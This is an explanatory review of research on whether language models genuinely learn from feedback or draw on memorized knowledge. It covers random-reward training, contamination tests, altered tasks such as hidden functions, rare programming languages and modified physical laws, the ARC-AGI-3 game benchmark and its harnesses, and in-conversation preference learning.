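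Coin-toss rewards provably contain no information about which answers are correct. Replacing the answer key with any other key would leave the distribution of training runs unchanged. Under the causal definition, the average gain from random rewards is therefore not learning from feedback, whether that gain comes from memory, habit or format. This conclusion does not extend to a run picked out as the best, because someone has to consult the answer key to find it.

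A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), calls the dispute unresolved because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Memorization very probably contributed to Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but Mao's results show that random rewards can raise scores without memorization. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* (2026) now recommends routinely using false rewards as a control, much like the random rewards that others have placed in prompts.

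### What the completion test can miss

Alibaba has not published the training data for its Qwen models, so nobody outside the company can search it for MATH-500. The completion test is a substitute, and it is much more informative when a model passes than when it fails.

A model that completes hundreds of problems word for word has almost certainly seen them, provided that enough of each problem was removed. Contest problems often end in stock phrases that are easy to guess. When Wu and colleagues removed only the last 20% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025 and Llama completed 3, although neither model should have seen them.

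Passing still doesn't show that the model needs to recall the solution, because it may also be able to solve the problem without doing so. To measure how much it depends on recall, researchers need perturbed tasks, in which the numbers or wording are changed.

Failing the completion test proves much less than passing it. A model may have been trained on a translation, a paraphrase, or a solution that never quotes the question. It may also have memorized the answer but produce it only when given the full problem, or produce the right continuation only in some samples, which a test that takes just the most probable tokens would miss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 1 of MinervaMath's 272 problems when given the first 60% of each, yet Yan and colleagues found that false rewards greatly raised its score on the benchmark, which they treated as contaminated. Either the model has memorized these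 problems in a form the completion test can't detect, or the gain has another cause.

Using problems published after a model's training data end avoids most of this uncertainty, but the developer must have stated that date correctly, and a new problem can closely resemble an old one. Generated problems are safer because the experimenter controls the numbers, though a model may still have practiced the same type of problem thousands of times. OLMo's training data are public, so researchers could search them for each problem and measure how often the completion test misses one that is there.

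## Unfamiliar functions, programming languages and physical laws

Researchers can also use altered tasks to show how much of a model's improvement from feedback depends on memory. They give the model several rounds of feedback on a familiar task and on an altered version that needs the same skills and returns the same kind of feedback, then compare how much it improves on each.

Suppose a model improves from 40% to 70% on the familiar task and from 10% to 40% on the altered one. Memory raised its starting score by 30 points, but it improves just as much without that help. If the model improves only from 10% to 12% on the altered task, memory probably accounts for much of the improvement on the familiar one, as long as the altered task is no harder to improve on.

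That condition is difficult to meet, because most alterations also make a task longer or messier. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems, for example, were new to the model but also had awkward decimals. One safeguard is to give both versions of the task to a program that has no memory of either, such as a classical optimizer. If its results stay the same while the model's get worse, added difficulty is an unlikely explanation. The feedback also has to stay as easy to understand as before.

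Redko and colleagues tried three kinds of unfamiliar task: hidden mathematical functions, a rare programming language and unusual input sizes.

### Fifty tries at a hidden function

The model searches for the numbers that give the lowest loss on a hidden function. It proposes a set of numbers, and software returns the loss. The prompt gives the allowed range and every earlier proposal with its loss, but not the formula. Each model had 50 tries per function.

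Its main competitor was CMA-ES, a classical optimizer that samples points from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the points with the lowest losses. The table shows the number of functions on which each method found the lower loss, averaged over gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It also shows coverage, a measure of how widely each method searched.

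| Functions | Model wins | CMA-ES wins | Model coverage | CMA-ES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, two numbers | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
| Physical systems, two numbers | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
| Standard tests, two numbers | 26 | 22 | 26% | 37% |
| Standard tests, five numbers | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

In the physical tasks, the two numbers are settings of a system such as a spring, a pendulum or an electrical circuit, and the loss measures how far the system's behavior is from a target.

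Redko and colleagues attribute the difference to the shapes of the functions. The invented functions have many low points, so going downhill from almost anywhere works, while the physical systems have isolated low points that take a wider search to find. The invented functions may be easier still, because each loss is the absolute value of a formula, |F(x, y)|. Wherever F changes from positive to negative, the loss is zero along a whole curve, and a search that keeps going in one direction has a good chance of crossing it. Counting wins also ignores margins, so a method gets full credit for slightly improving a nearly perfect answer.

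The prompt hid the formula in all four sets, so the experiment did not compare familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones. An experimenter could make that comparison by running the physical tasks twice, adding the system's name and formula to the prompt the second time. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) provides a platform for experiments of this kind, which lets the experimenter control how much prior knowledge the agent receives.

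The experiment also had no blind resampling, but the timing of the best try is some evidence that the models used the losses. If 50 tries are independent, the best is equally likely to be any of them and comes at try 25.5 on average. The models' best try came at try 40 on average for the invented functions and at try 46 for the physical systems.

Doubling the budget to 100 tries on the five-number tests widened the gap. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 12 wins against 36 to 5 against 43. The late timing therefore probably doesn't mean that the models only needed more tries.

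### Staying near the best point

To calculate coverage, Redko and colleagues find the center of all the points tried so far and the distance r from there to the farthest one. For two numbers, coverage is the area of a circle with that radius, divided by the area of the search region:

coverage = πr² / area

This measure is rough because a single distant point can make it large. If 49 points are at one spot in a square and the fiftieth is half a side away, r is 0.49 of a side and coverage is about 75%, even though the method has tried only two places.

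A second measure avoids this problem. It divides the straight-line distance from the first point to the last by the length of the whole path, so it is 1 for a straight line and about 0.14 for a 50-step random walk. The models mostly kept moving in one direction, averaging between 0.53 and 0.68 on the four sets, while CMA-ES averaged between 0.11 and 0.18.

In a smaller experiment, Redko and colleagues tested what determines a model's next step. They showed each model ten random points with their losses and asked it for five more points. All three models next proposed a point close to the best of the ten, not the most recent one. Telling the models to work like a Bayesian optimizer, which deliberately tests regions it is uncertain about, made no difference.

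Staying near the best of ten random points is a narrow way to search, but it does use feedback. That point could be anywhere, so a model could stay near it only by using the losses. GPT-6 Astra similarly followed the best average score in its history. The prompt also included the lowest loss so far, which made the best point easy to look up.

Redko and colleagues conclude that the performance of such systems depends more on knowledge from training than on accumulated feedback. They also count refining the best point as prior knowledge, a strategy the models use by default when they have no knowledge of the function. That may be right, but it does not mean that the models recall solutions. These functions were hidden and most were newly generated, and the models still improved by using the losses, though often less effectively than CMA-ES.

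### A common and a rare language for graphics cards

The programming experiments come closer to a true perturbed task. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics card, for example to multiply two matrices. Programmers often write kernels in CUDA, a language from the chipmaker Nvidia. TVM IR, the internal language of the TVM compiler, is much rarer in public code.

Redko and colleagues also checked how confidently two of the models wrote each language by measuring entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. One model's average entropy was 1.7 times as high for TVM IR as for CUDA, and the other's was 1.6 times as high. The models may know TVM IR less well, but the difference could also arise if TVM IR offers more ways to write the same thing.

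The main experiment used 100 kernels at each of two levels of difficulty, in both the usual sizes and much smaller ones. In each of five rounds, software compiled, tested and timed the model's program. A language model then turned the result into a diagnosis or a suggestion, and another model call wrote the next version. The table shows the percentage of programs that compiled and gave correct results, averaged over the four sets of kernels.

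| Model | CUDA, round 1 | CUDA, round 5 | TVM IR, round 1 | TVM IR, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43 | 53 | 47 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 11 | 20 | 56 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47 | 64 | 65 | 50 |

The share of correct programs rose for CUDA in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and kernel set, and fell for TVM IR in all twelve.

Surprisingly, the models started out better in TVM IR, the rare language, than in CUDA. They had more help with TVM IR, because the prompt contained a working but slow program and a guide to the syntax. For CUDA, they had to translate a program written in PyTorch, a Python library.

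The different starting points could produce opposite trends even if feedback worked equally well in both languages. Suppose each revision leaves 80% of correct programs correct and repairs 30% of broken ones. The share of correct programs then moves toward 60%. A share of 34% rises to 47% after one revision, while a share of 78% falls to 69%. The TVM IR instructions also required the model to make at least one change every round, even to a correct program.

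This can't be the whole explanation, though. On one set of kernels at the usual sizes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro started with 43% correct in CUDA and 44% in TVM IR. By the fifth round, it had risen to 73% in CUDA but fallen to 35% in TVM IR.

Software can keep the best version from any round, so the decline also doesn't mean that more rounds gave the user a worse program. Redko and colleagues counted how many kernels had improved on their first version by the fifth round, and this gain was larger in TVM IR.

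### What a rare language takes away

Redko and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that iteration helps when a model has strong prior knowledge of a language and hurts when it doesn't. The data are consistent with this interpretation but don't show that the improvement in CUDA came from recall.

A rare programming language makes it harder for a model to recall good kernels, but also to write valid code and understand compiler errors, so a model that learns from feedback would do worse too. Stechly and colleagues' disguised version of Blocksworld had a similar ambiguity.

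The feedback may also have been worse for TVM IR, because a language model wrote the diagnoses and presumably understood broken TVM IR programs less well than broken CUDA ones. The two tasks therefore differed in their starting material, instructions and feedback as well as in familiarity. Redko and colleagues acknowledge that the task was set up differently for CUDA and TVM IR, so they can't attribute the result to familiarity alone.

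Shuffling the feedback would help separate these explanations. In each round, the software could give the model a diagnosis of someone else's kernel in the same language. If CUDA programs still improved, the model would not need accurate feedback to improve them. If they stopped improving, the model must have been using the accurate feedback, even if it also knew a lot about CUDA.

Redko and colleagues' comparison of the loop with a sampling method doesn't replace this control. The sampling method wrote five programs independently, then a sixth after seeing feedback on all five. The loop improved more kernels in most settings, but it got credit for an improvement in any of rounds two to five, while the sampling method got credit only for its sixth program. Taking the best of five independent programs would have been a fairer baseline.

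In *FGSS-BO*, Chen, Ling and colleagues (2026) scrambled feedback in an optimization loop that used past data to search for good laboratory settings. GPT-4o mini kept a list of hypotheses about which settings to change, and the researchers permuted only the feedback that updated this list. True feedback gave a better final result on average, but permuted feedback gave better results over the course of the search. The confidence intervals for both differences included zero. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because the model was small and old and another part of the system still used the true results.

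### Unusual sizes

Changing the size of the matrices is a cleaner alteration than changing the programming language, because only the dimensions change, not the operation or the syntax. In one task, the dimensions fell from 2,048, 8,192 and 4,096 to 128, 512 and 256.

This experiment compared the language models with MetaSchedule, a classical tuner that changes a TVM IR program, measures its speed and uses the results to predict which further changes are worth testing. At the usual sizes, MetaSchedule and the language models performed about equally well. At the small sizes, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel 65% to 71% of the time, depending on the language model.

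The design didn't give both methods the same number of programs to test. This can't easily explain why their relative performance changed with kernel size, but small kernels may also suit MetaSchedule better. On average, 68% of the models' first TVM IR programs were correct at small sizes, compared with 44% at the usual ones, but at small sizes their programs were slower than MetaSchedule's.

Redko and colleagues suspect that the models reuse settings that suit common sizes. To test this, they asked the models for CUDA kernels at ten sizes, without giving any feedback. The same few settings kept appearing, even when the prompt said to optimize for the stated size. For example, about 80% of the programs for one kernel used 256 threads (parallel workers) per group.

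These habits slowed the kernels mostly at large sizes. On a large softmax, an operation that turns scores into probabilities, using 256 threads took 1.76 times as long as using the best setting. At the smallest sizes tested, the usual settings were only 1% to 3% slower. That difference is enough to decide a close comparison, but it is weak evidence that fixed habits caused the defeats on small kernels.

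A fairer comparison kept the CUDA code fixed and gave each method 50 tries at adjusting the code's settings. Optuna-TPE, a classical optimizer, found faster settings than gpt-oss-120b on 14 of 18 workloads. The model again searched narrowly. For softmax, 84% of the thread counts it tried were in the lowest part of the range, compared with 14% for Optuna-TPE. An unfamiliar language or syntax errors can't explain this result, because CUDA is the familiar language and the model didn't have to write any code.

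### Altered laws of physics

Scientific laws are easy to alter, because a small change to a formula makes the textbook version wrong. In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) changed 12 laws into 108 new ones and placed each in three simulated settings, making 324 tasks. The model can run up to ten rounds of experiments, with up to 20 measurements in each, before submitting one formula. The formula must have the right form, but its constants don't have to be exact.

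Gravity is an example of how an alteration works. Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. In the last two columns, the masses start out equal.

| Version | Force | Doubling the distance | Doubling one mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | G m₁m₂ / r² | divides it by 4 | multiplies it by 2 |
| Easy | G m₁m₂ / r^1.5 | divides it by 2.83 | multiplies it by 2 |
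| Medium | G (m₁m₂)² / r^1.5 | divides it by 2.83 | multiplies it by 4 |
| Hard | G (m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5 | divides it by 2.83 | multiplies it by 2.25 |

The constant's units change to keep each formula consistent. A model can find the new exponent by doubling the distance, since 2^1.5 is about 2.83. The hard version takes another step, because doubling one mass multiplies the force by 2.25, which a power of that mass could also explain. If the force did depend on such a power, quadrupling the mass would multiply the force by 2.25², or about 5.06. The simulator gives 6.25, so the masses must combine in some other way.

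Zheng and colleagues also asked three models to guess the altered laws from a description, without any measurements. All three scored zero, even with a hint that the laws had changed. For the medium version of gravity, GPT-4.1 guessed that the force is inversely proportional to the cube of the distance.

The same test exposed a weakness in LLM-SRBench, an earlier benchmark. Some of its problems rearrange a known equation, for instance by asking for the mass of an oscillating object instead of its energy. Without data, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 2% of these problems, but GPT-4.1 solved 35%. A capable model can recall the original equation and rearrange it. An alteration that prevents one model from relying on recall may not stop a more capable one, so researchers need to check again as models improve.

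Using measurements, GPT-5 found 75.9% of NewtonBench's laws. Neither extra tries nor recall can explain this, because the model submits only one formula and the original law would be the wrong answer. This is strong evidence that a language model can work out something new from data in its context. The data describe the simulated world, and the model has to work out for itself whether they fit its current formula, so they are not quite feedback in the sense used so far.

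### Checking formulas against the evidence

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that adds that missing feedback. It compares every formula the model has proposed with all the measurements so far and reports which measurements support or contradict each formula. The table gives the percentage of NewtonBench laws found by a plain agent, by an agent that considers four candidates for each proposal, and by the full system.

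| Model | Plain agent | Four candidates | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 49.9 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 | 67.0 | 72.1 |

These November 2026 scores are all below GPT-5's from 2025, but they come from lighter models. All the methods had the same experimental budget. Considering more candidates added at most 3.3 points, and the full system added another 5.1 to 12.7. Some of that second gain may come from a final review, in which the model can revise its formula or run more experiments before submitting.

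Models may have trouble choosing among candidate solutions on their own. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that agents often fail to submit the best law they have found.

In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 NewtonBench tasks without descriptions or meaningful variable names, which left even less for the model to recall. Software fitted the model's proposed formulas to the data and reported where they were wrong. Predictions were more accurate this way than when the model worked directly from the measurements, and the numerical feedback contributed to the gain.

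Sometimes a model goes back to the familiar law even after its own data have ruled it out. In one NewtonBench run, Gemini 2.5 Flash tested the textbook formula for heat, Q = mcΔT, and found it was wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 in one case. After a few simple variations also failed, it submitted the textbook formula anyway, calling it the most universally recognized form. Yu and colleagues found that in 15.7% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite kept a belief despite recognizing evidence against it. The full system reduced this to 9.5%. They did not report how many of those beliefs were the original laws.

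### Distance from the textbook and difficulty

NewtonBench doesn't hold difficulty constant as its laws become less familiar, because Zheng and colleagues required their alterations to make the formulas more complex. GPT-5's scores suggest that unfamiliarity alone did little harm. When GPT-5 could measure the law directly, it found 90.3% of the easy versions and 87.5% of the hard ones. When the law was one part of a complicated system, its scores fell to 72.9% and 40.3%.

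It would be useful to also test the original laws, with disguised names, in the same settings. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a similar baseline. One of its simulated rooms has ordinary physics, and each of the others has one law changed.

NewtonBench also gives the model the relevant variables. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticizes benchmarks of this kind for leaving the conceptual part of discovery largely untested. Someone who knows that gravity depends on two masses and a distance already has most of the altered law and can get the rest only from the measurements.

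The altered laws have been public since October 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. Zheng and colleagues tested only three models without measurements, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1, and all three scored zero. Repeating this test on each new model would show whether it has memorized the altered laws.

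## Games that no model has seen

A newly invented game can give a model much less to recognize than a familiar task with altered details, because the game's designers can withhold the rules, the goal and the purpose of each control. If they have never published the game, the training data can't contain a solution to it, and a list of moves remembered from another game will almost certainly fail. The model has to find out what each action does by trying it.

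General knowledge of games is harder to exclude than memorized solutions. A model trained on text about thousands of puzzles may predict that walls block movement, that a shrinking bar stands for energy, and that two similar shapes need to be matched. It may therefore be able to guess some of the rules before its first move.

### How a game unfolds

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a benchmark of 135 such games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. Each action produces a new frame or a short animation, and nothing changes between actions. In the official prompt, a model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to submit an action.

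Every game has several levels, and the first is a wordless tutorial. In a game called LS20, the player carries a symbol that must match a target. Some markers rotate the symbol or change its color. Energy is limited, and each refueling station works only once. A player might discover what the color marker does by touching it and seeing the symbol turn from orange to blue.

The player therefore receives mostly information about how the game works. The only direct feedback on success is reaching the next level or failing the current one. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, models never see their score while playing.

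The designers allowed only what they call core knowledge, such as basic geometry, simple physics, and the ideas that objects persist and that some objects pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They checked that two games were different enough by testing whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. That test compares the games with each other, so it can't measure how much they resemble the many video games described in models' training data.

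The designers also ran random play for up to a million steps and required that it beat no level after the tutorial, so luck is a poor explanation for reaching later levels. A more systematic search can do better without a language model. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition scored 12.58% on three hidden games using a small neural network that learned which actions changed the frame.

### Scoring by the number of actions

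ARC-AGI-3 penalizes trial and error by counting actions. If the human reference for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the reference scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores 0. (The benchmark's paper prints the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but its text sets the maximum at 115%. The version above follows Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*.)

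Later levels count for more. If a game has n levels and the agent completes the first k, the game score is the smaller of these two numbers:

weighted average = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

cap = (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The cap prevents very efficient play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose an agent playing a three-level game matches the human reference on level 1, needs twice as many actions on level 2 and fails level 3. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, so its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 6 = 25%. The cap is 3/6 = 50%, so it doesn't change this score.

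This scoring partly controls for extra tries, since an agent can't earn a high score by trying everything. But it counts only actions in the game, and ignores reasoning, running code and rehearsing moves in a simulation, however much computing they take.

### People and models at launch

The Foundation set the human baseline by testing members of the public at a center in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game without instructions, and the designers kept only games that at least two of the ten solved completely on first play. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

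The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical visitor could solve them all. The human reference for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so on a hard level the reference reflects only the more successful players.

The Foundation divided the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The Foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models through their online services, and reserves another 55 fully private games for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics. Official scores exclude the public games because anyone can design a system around them. The Foundation demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100% on all 25 through recall alone, by replaying people's moves.

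At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. If every game had six levels, an agent that matched people on level 1 of a game and then failed would score 1/21, or 4.8%, on that game. An agent that did this in about six of the 55 games and scored zero in the others would match Opus 4.6's total.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

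The table shows how official scores have changed, with the newest taken from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100.00% |

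Smaller models still do badly. Inkling 2 Small, also from November, scored 2.55%.

Part of the rise comes from a change in the harness, the software that passes frames to the model, returns its actions and manages its memory. The Foundation now uses two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model must select what to keep in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories using the provider's tools.

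At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The weights and games were the same, so the extra 36 points came from better access to what the model had already seen and thought.

According to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 also used the Provider Adapter when it got its perfect score. ARC Prize's list does not give the harness for each score, so small differences between the top models may not be meaningful.

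Astra is still close to a bare model even with the Provider Adapter, because the adapter contains no advice about the games. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human reference on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Astra kept detailed notes in a shorthand it had invented, but the people had no scratch pad, so part of Astra's advantage may come from better record-keeping.

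### Schema and VISTA

Other systems add much more software to the model. In Schema, the model writes a program that predicts the next frame from the current one and the chosen action. The harness runs this program on every recorded action and reports each wrong prediction, and the model revises the program. The model can then use the program to search for a route to the goal without taking any actions in the game. When the model carries out a plan, the harness cancels the remaining actions at the first wrong prediction.

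Schema raised Claude Fable 5's score on the 25 public games from 58.7% to 99.2%. The model got the lower score in Claude Code, an ordinary coding tool that also lets it run programs and keep notes. With the official basic harness, it scored about 20%.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, reached similar scores without having the model write programs. VISTA shows the model pictures and stores every frame, and the model can return to any of them and zoom in. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games with it, compared with 40.68% in the official harness, and used 57.4% fewer actions than the human reference. Han and colleagues also built the system up step by step with GPT-5.6 Sol:

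| Setup, each row adding to the one above | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness, frames as grids of numbers | 13.33% |
| Pictures instead of numbers | 47.32% |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66% |
| One continuous conversation, condensed when too long | 65.82% |
| Two note files and advice on building a model of the game | 70.05% |
| Stored frames that the model can inspect | 94.10% |
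| Exact pixel values | 99.00% |

Pictures produced the largest single gain, although the score stayed about the same when Han and colleagues put number grids back into the finished system. The gain suggests that Sol had trouble reading the grids, but pictures may also have helped in the basic harness by leaving more room in the context. A grid takes up roughly 4,000 tokens and a picture about 308.

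Neither system's headline score comes from hidden games. A gain on one game also may not carry over to another. In the Foundation's tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

### How public games reach later models

Once a game is public, it can end up in the training data of later models. People post solutions and discuss its rules, and ARC Prize publishes replays of models playing the public games, some with the models' reasoning.

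There are signs that this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which present static puzzles as grids of numbers. Each number stands for a color, but the Foundation's test prompt didn't name the benchmark or explain the color code. Gemini 3 Deep Think still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. The Foundation concludes that ARC data are well represented in the model.

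A developer can also prepare a model for hidden games without seeing them. The Foundation describes how a model can generate new puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of examples, the model may have practiced a puzzle that closely resembles a hidden one. It would still have to look at the hidden puzzle, but it would have much less to work out.

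Training dates make recall an unlikely explanation for most of Schema's results. The stated cutoffs for its three models are January or February 2026, and most of the public games appeared in March. LS20 is an exception because it was one of three games released for the July 2025 preview. VISTA used Opus 5, which has a cutoff of May 2026. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the games having been in their models' training data.

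The public games are easier by design, so comparing a model's public and hidden scores can't establish whether it recalled memorized solutions. Opus 5 scored 40.68% on the public games and 30.16% on the hidden ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which has an earlier cutoff, scored 13.33% and 7.78%. Opus 5 has the larger gap in points, but Sol has the larger ratio of public to hidden score.

The semi-private games still carry some risk of leaks, though a smaller one, because testing a model through an online service sends every frame to the company that runs the service. The fully private games avoid this because competition entries can run offline. Tufa Labs won that competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal's report of the results released on December 4. Entrants can design their systems for this kind of game, so the score is weak evidence of how well a model would do on its own, but leaked solutions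 are very unlikely to explain it.

### The same kind of puzzle in text

A model may fail a new game because it can't learn the rules or because it misreads the screen. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out misreading in *DiG-bench*, a set of 70 games that display short strings of text, often a single line. The player acts by typing one character at a time. The rules and goals are again hidden; in one game, for example, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many games have a creative mode, in which the player can experiment without using up the level's limited steps.

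At least one person beat each game on a first attempt. Opus 5 beat 50 of the 70 and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark does not penalize extra steps within the limit, so a player can try experiments that don't lead directly to the goal.

Battleday and colleagues also wrote text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, in a median of 24 steps per level, compared with 23 for people. The same model scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games. Its training data end in January 2025, before any of the original games appeared, so it can't have memorized them.

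The result suggests that perception causes some of the failures on ARC-AGI-3, but the comparison is rough. The text games are not exact copies, because some original puzzles depend on spatial layout. The originals were public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. The study also pooled runs from two harnesses and used Gemini's best run on each game. Short strings make the history easier to remember as well as to read, so memory could explain part of the improvement.

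The Foundation's tests support the same conclusion as VISTA's. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the Duke harness through the usual interface, so the frame format did not prevent it from playing that game well. A low score with minimal software may therefore reflect poor memory or perception as much as an inability to learn rules.

### What a win shows

An agent that wins most levels of an unpublished game must have used its observations, because neither recall nor luck would be enough. But the score doesn't show which observations mattered, or how much the agent had to learn from the results of its actions.

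A model may sometimes be able to identify a game's rules from the first frame alone. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes tests on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though the tests can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

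The same doubt applies to an example from Schema. In a large maze world, GPT-6 Astra added a rule to its program that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it used the rule to solve a new ice maze in 38 moves, and the program predicted each one correctly. The model clearly used the new room's layout. But sliding on ice is common in video games, so the model may have needed only one slide to confirm what it already expected.

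An experimenter could measure this kind of guessing by showing the agent only the first frame of each level and asking for the full sequence of moves. Comparing that with normal play would show how much the agent benefits from seeing the results of its actions. A narrower test could hide one kind of result, for instance by always showing the symbol in LS20 in gray so that the agent never sees the color marker change it. If the agent normally learns the color rule from those changes, it should now fail to plan around color but still handle rotation.

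Some published comparisons come close to this. VISTA's score rose from 70.05% to 94.10% when the model could look at earlier frames, which suggests that past observations were useful. However, the same tools let it enlarge the current frame, so some of the gain may come from seeing better. Battleday and colleagues instead told Gemini the rules of each game. It then won 69 of the 70 games, up from 18, and almost stopped using creative mode. Finding the rules was evidently the hard part, but the comparison doesn't show which observations revealed them in the 18 games Gemini won unaided.

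Schema leaves a more detailed record, because the model's beliefs are written out as a program. In one LS20 example, the program correctly predicted 138 of 139 recorded actions, missing only the one in which the symbol unexpectedly turned blue. After the model revised the program, it predicted all 139 correctly. This links a change in the model's beliefs to a specific observation, although a controlled test would have to alter the frame in which the symbol turned blue and check that the revision changed too.

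Changing a rule in the middle of a game would help test whether an agent is learning from feedback. Suppose a marker turns the symbol blue on the first three levels and rotates it on the fourth, with no warning. The tutorial and the marker's appearance stay the same. An agent that relies on current results should predict wrongly once and then change its route, while one that relies on old notes or on knowledge of similar games should keep expecting blue. Half the runs should teach the two rules in the opposite order, in case one is easier to guess. The test would count the actions between the first frame that contradicts the old rule and the first move that fits the new one. Runs in which the rule stays the same would provide a comparison.

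One of Schema's ablations suggests what that measure might detect. When Zeng and colleagues turned off the check that stops a plan after a wrong prediction, Claude Opus 4.8's score on the ten longest public games fell from 72.9% to 52.4%. In LS20, the agent had wrongly assumed that refueling stations could be used again. The first frame that contradicted this assumption arrived in time for the agent to change its plan, but it continued with the old plan for 42 more actions, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

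## Learning a user's preferences in conversation

An assistant that recommends what a person wants may have learned that person's preferences from earlier choices, or it may just know what most people like. Suppose it has to recommend either a cheap, slow flight or an expensive, fast one. If 75% of users prefer the cheap flight, an assistant that always recommends it is right 75% of the time without learning anything about individual users. If users are evenly split, the same assistant is right 50% of the time, no better than random guessing.

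A model's knowledge of the average user is a useful prior, but it makes a good score hard to interpret because most people in a realistic test resemble the average. In the robot experiments, people's preferences guided the writing of reward functions, whereas in the studies below the model has to predict a user's next choice from earlier ones.

### A user with a hidden preference

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight-booking task in which no preference is more common than its opposite. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all converted to numbers between 0 and 1. A simulated user gives each feature a fixed weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and chooses the flight with the highest weighted sum. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and 1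 means a strong preference for expensive ones. Excluding the user whose weights are all 0, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

The conversation lasts five rounds. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights, and the user replies that the recommendation was right or names the flight it preferred. The user never mentions the weights. After every round, Qiu and colleagues also tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights, without telling it how it did.

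They compared the models with an ideal reasoner that uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. A smaller example shows how it works. Suppose there are only two kinds of user, and the assistant starts with a probability of 0.8 that this one is price-minded and 0.2 that this one is time-minded. The user then picks an expensive, fast flight over a cheap, slow one. A price-minded user would do that with probability 0.1 and a time-minded user with probability 0.8. The new probability that the user is time-minded is

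(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

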